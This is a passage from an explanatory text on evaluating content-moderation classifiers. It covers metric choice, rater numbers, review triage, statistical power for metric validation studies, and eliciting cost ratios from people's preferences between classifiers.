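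Flores and colleagues recommend precision among the top items when the capacity is known. When it isn't, AUC covers all possible cut-offs. The choice of metric can change which method scores higher. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to find the quarter of 1,000 posts on which human raters disagreed most. Their method asks five differently prompted copies of a language model to judge each post, then compares both their decisions and their reasons. Its AUC was 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 of a classifier trained on examples of human disagreement. Its F1, which uses a single cut-off, was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.56. These differences are too small to show that either method is better. Still, a platform that knows how many posts it can review has no reason to use a metric that averages over other capacities.

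Having only five raters per post is a bigger problem here than for removal. A post that divides the public evenly gets a 4–1 or unanimous vote 37.5% of the time. A post that only 10% of people object to gets a 3–2 vote, in either direction, 8% of the time. If one post in ten divides the public evenly and the rest divide it 90% to 10%, only 46% of the posts with a 3–2 vote divide the public evenly. The platform should therefore collect extra ratings on a random sample of its test posts, including some on which the first five raters agreed.

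Extra ratings on the training posts also help, because Kohli found that learning to recognize disputed items takes more raters than learning to match vote shares.

The platform must also decide whether it wants human reviewers to settle posts on which reasonable people disagree or to catch the classifier's most serious mistakes. Yadav shows that these aims can require opposite signals. A cheap commercial model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 142,658 online comments. One signal was how close its main answer was to 50%. The other was its average uncertainty about six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults.

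| Aim | Main answer close to 50% | Uncertainty about six kinds of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the most disputed comments (AUC, higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Reducing the cost of automatic decisions (lower is better) | 0.504 | 0.542 |

Random selection would score 0.5 on the first aim and 0.546 on the second. Disputed comments were a poor choice for reducing the total penalty because Yadav set penalties of 5 for a missed harmful comment, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a human review. Removing a comment that half of people object to carries a penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so sending it to a reviewer does not reduce the penalty.

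The first signal's advantage at reducing harm from wrong decisions was partly luck. Because the model was overconfident, comments it rated at 50% had an average human share of 24%, so the signal happened to select comments near the removal cut-off of 17%. When a missed comment was only twice as bad as a wrongful removal, the second signal reduced harm more. The second signal's advantage at finding disputes didn't carry over to a hate-speech dataset, where its AUC was 0.52.

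If the aim is to catch mistakes, the metrics in Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, are more suitable. Review efficiency is the share of reviewed posts that the model would have got wrong, and

combined accuracy = model accuracy + share of posts reviewed × review efficiency

If a model is right on 90% of posts, and reviewers check 10% of posts, of which the model would have got 40% wrong, the combined accuracy is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 94%. This formula assumes that reviewers are always right, so it doesn't suit posts on which reasonable people disagree. In one set of experiments, the Brier score was a poor guide to how well models worked with reviewers.

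### Estimating how many people would object

For the third use, the size of every error matters, and five raters are only a sample of the public. The platform needs a metric that gives the true share the best expected score, however many raters there are. This rules out Manhattan distance, although it also happens to rank Z first on these six posts.

Squared error and cross-entropy both remain candidates. The mean KL divergence, which ranks classifiers exactly as cross-entropy does, is 0.13 for X, 0.24 for Y and 0.03 for Z. Squared error gives the same order, so the platform can choose Z without deciding between the two metrics or paying for new judgements.

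### How many systems an experiment needs

Sometimes the remaining metrics do choose different systems, and researchers then often check which metric correlates better with human scores. This takes far more systems than most studies have. Suppose the true correlations are 0.6 and 0.7. Fisher's z transformation puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error barely depends on their size:

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

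This gives 0.693 for the first metric and 0.867 for the second, a difference of 0.174. With n systems, each value has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the difference must be 2.8 times its own standard error. If researchers test the two metrics on separate sets of systems, each set needs

n = 3 + 2 × (2.8 / 0.174)² ≈ 520 systems

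Testing both metrics on the same systems requires fewer systems, because part of the random error affects both correlations in the same way. The study then needs about 370 systems if the two metrics' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other, and about 90 if they correlate at 0.9.

The lawyers' experiment had 13 training methods for each language model. Even with metrics that correlate at 0.9, a study of 13 systems would detect this difference only about one time in six. Extra judgements make each system's human score more precise but don't increase the number of systems.

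A shared first place in a metrics competition is weak evidence that the metrics are equally good. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) describes how the WMT translation contest used Williams' test, which compares two correlations measured on the same systems. In 2017, nine metrics shared first place for Chinese–English because no other metric was significantly better than any of them. But in a simulation with summarization data, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) found that the test had almost no chance of detecting a real difference between metrics at the system level. Similarly, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) concludes that when models are compared, inconclusive human evaluations often have too few judgements to detect a small improvement.

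A team choosing between two metrics can usually save money by asking people to judge only the pairs of outputs that the metrics rank in opposite orders. If people side with one metric 70% of the time, about 50 independent judgements give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If they side with it 60% of the time, the same chance requires about 190. The result applies only to the kinds of system and output in the sample, but that may be all the team needs.

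The best way to divide a budget between items and raters also depends on the metric. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items generally help every metric, while the benefit of more raters per item varies by metric.

### Inferring a metric from someone's choices

The removal example assumed that a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a missed post. Many people would struggle to give such a number but could still say which of two classifiers they prefer. Metric elicitation infers the number from these preferences.

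Suppose one classifier wrongly removes 10 posts and misses 40 that should be removed, while another wrongly removes 20 and misses 10. A moderator who prefers the first would rather miss 30 more posts than wrongly remove 10 more, so she considers a wrongful removal more than three times as bad as a miss. If she would not accept 50 more misses to avoid 10 wrongful removals, she considers a wrongful removal less than five times as bad. More comparisons narrow the range further.

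For two classes, the method usually assumes that the person's metric has the form

score = a × (share of true negatives) + (1 − a) × (share of true positives)

The best classifier for this metric predicts "positive" whenever the probability is at least a, so finding the weight means finding the person's preferred cut-off. The person compares classifiers at five evenly spaced cut-offs, an algorithm keeps the half of the range that contains the preferred one, and the process repeats. Five rounds of four comparisons narrow the weight to a range about 0.03 wide.

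More complicated metrics take more questions to elicit. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to metrics with squared terms, such as a penalty for the squared difference between two groups' error rates. The number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of classes, and the paper proves that no method can use many fewer. Its algorithm was tested on simulated users whose preferences had exactly the assumed form, so the tests show that it can recover such a metric but not whether real people's preferences fit one. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) covers metrics that combine the accuracy of each class with other costs and rewards.

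*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first metric elicitation study with real users. Ten people aged 25 to 28 compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer, using charts that showed the results for 100 patients. All ten considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their choices implied that it was from about 1.8 to 31 times as bad.

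Each participant then made 15 more choices between random pairs of classifiers. The inferred metrics predicted 73% to 100% of these choices, averaging 91%. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline, so we can't tell how good this result is. Since every participant considered missed cancers worse, a single metric that counted them as six times as bad might have predicted nearly as many choices. Some random pairs may also have been so easy that almost any sensible metric would have predicted the choice.

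They suggest using people's own guesses at the cost ratio as a baseline. Swapping metrics between participants would be another useful check. If someone else's metric predicts a participant's choices as well as the participant's own metric does, the personal questions add little.

Researchers also need to improve how they ask the questions. Participants wanted to see the share of cancers each classifier caught as well as the number, and a description of the harm from each error. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) argues that showing people abstract tables of numbers, some of which real classifiers may never produce, isn't very practical, and proposes using typical scenarios instead.

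Even a perfect elicitation method would recover only the preferences of the people who answered. If a moderator's choices imply a ratio of 3 and an abuse target's choices imply a ratio of 1, the two will want different cut-offs for removing posts. Elicitation can measure how much their preferences differ, but the platform still has to decide how much weight to give each of them.
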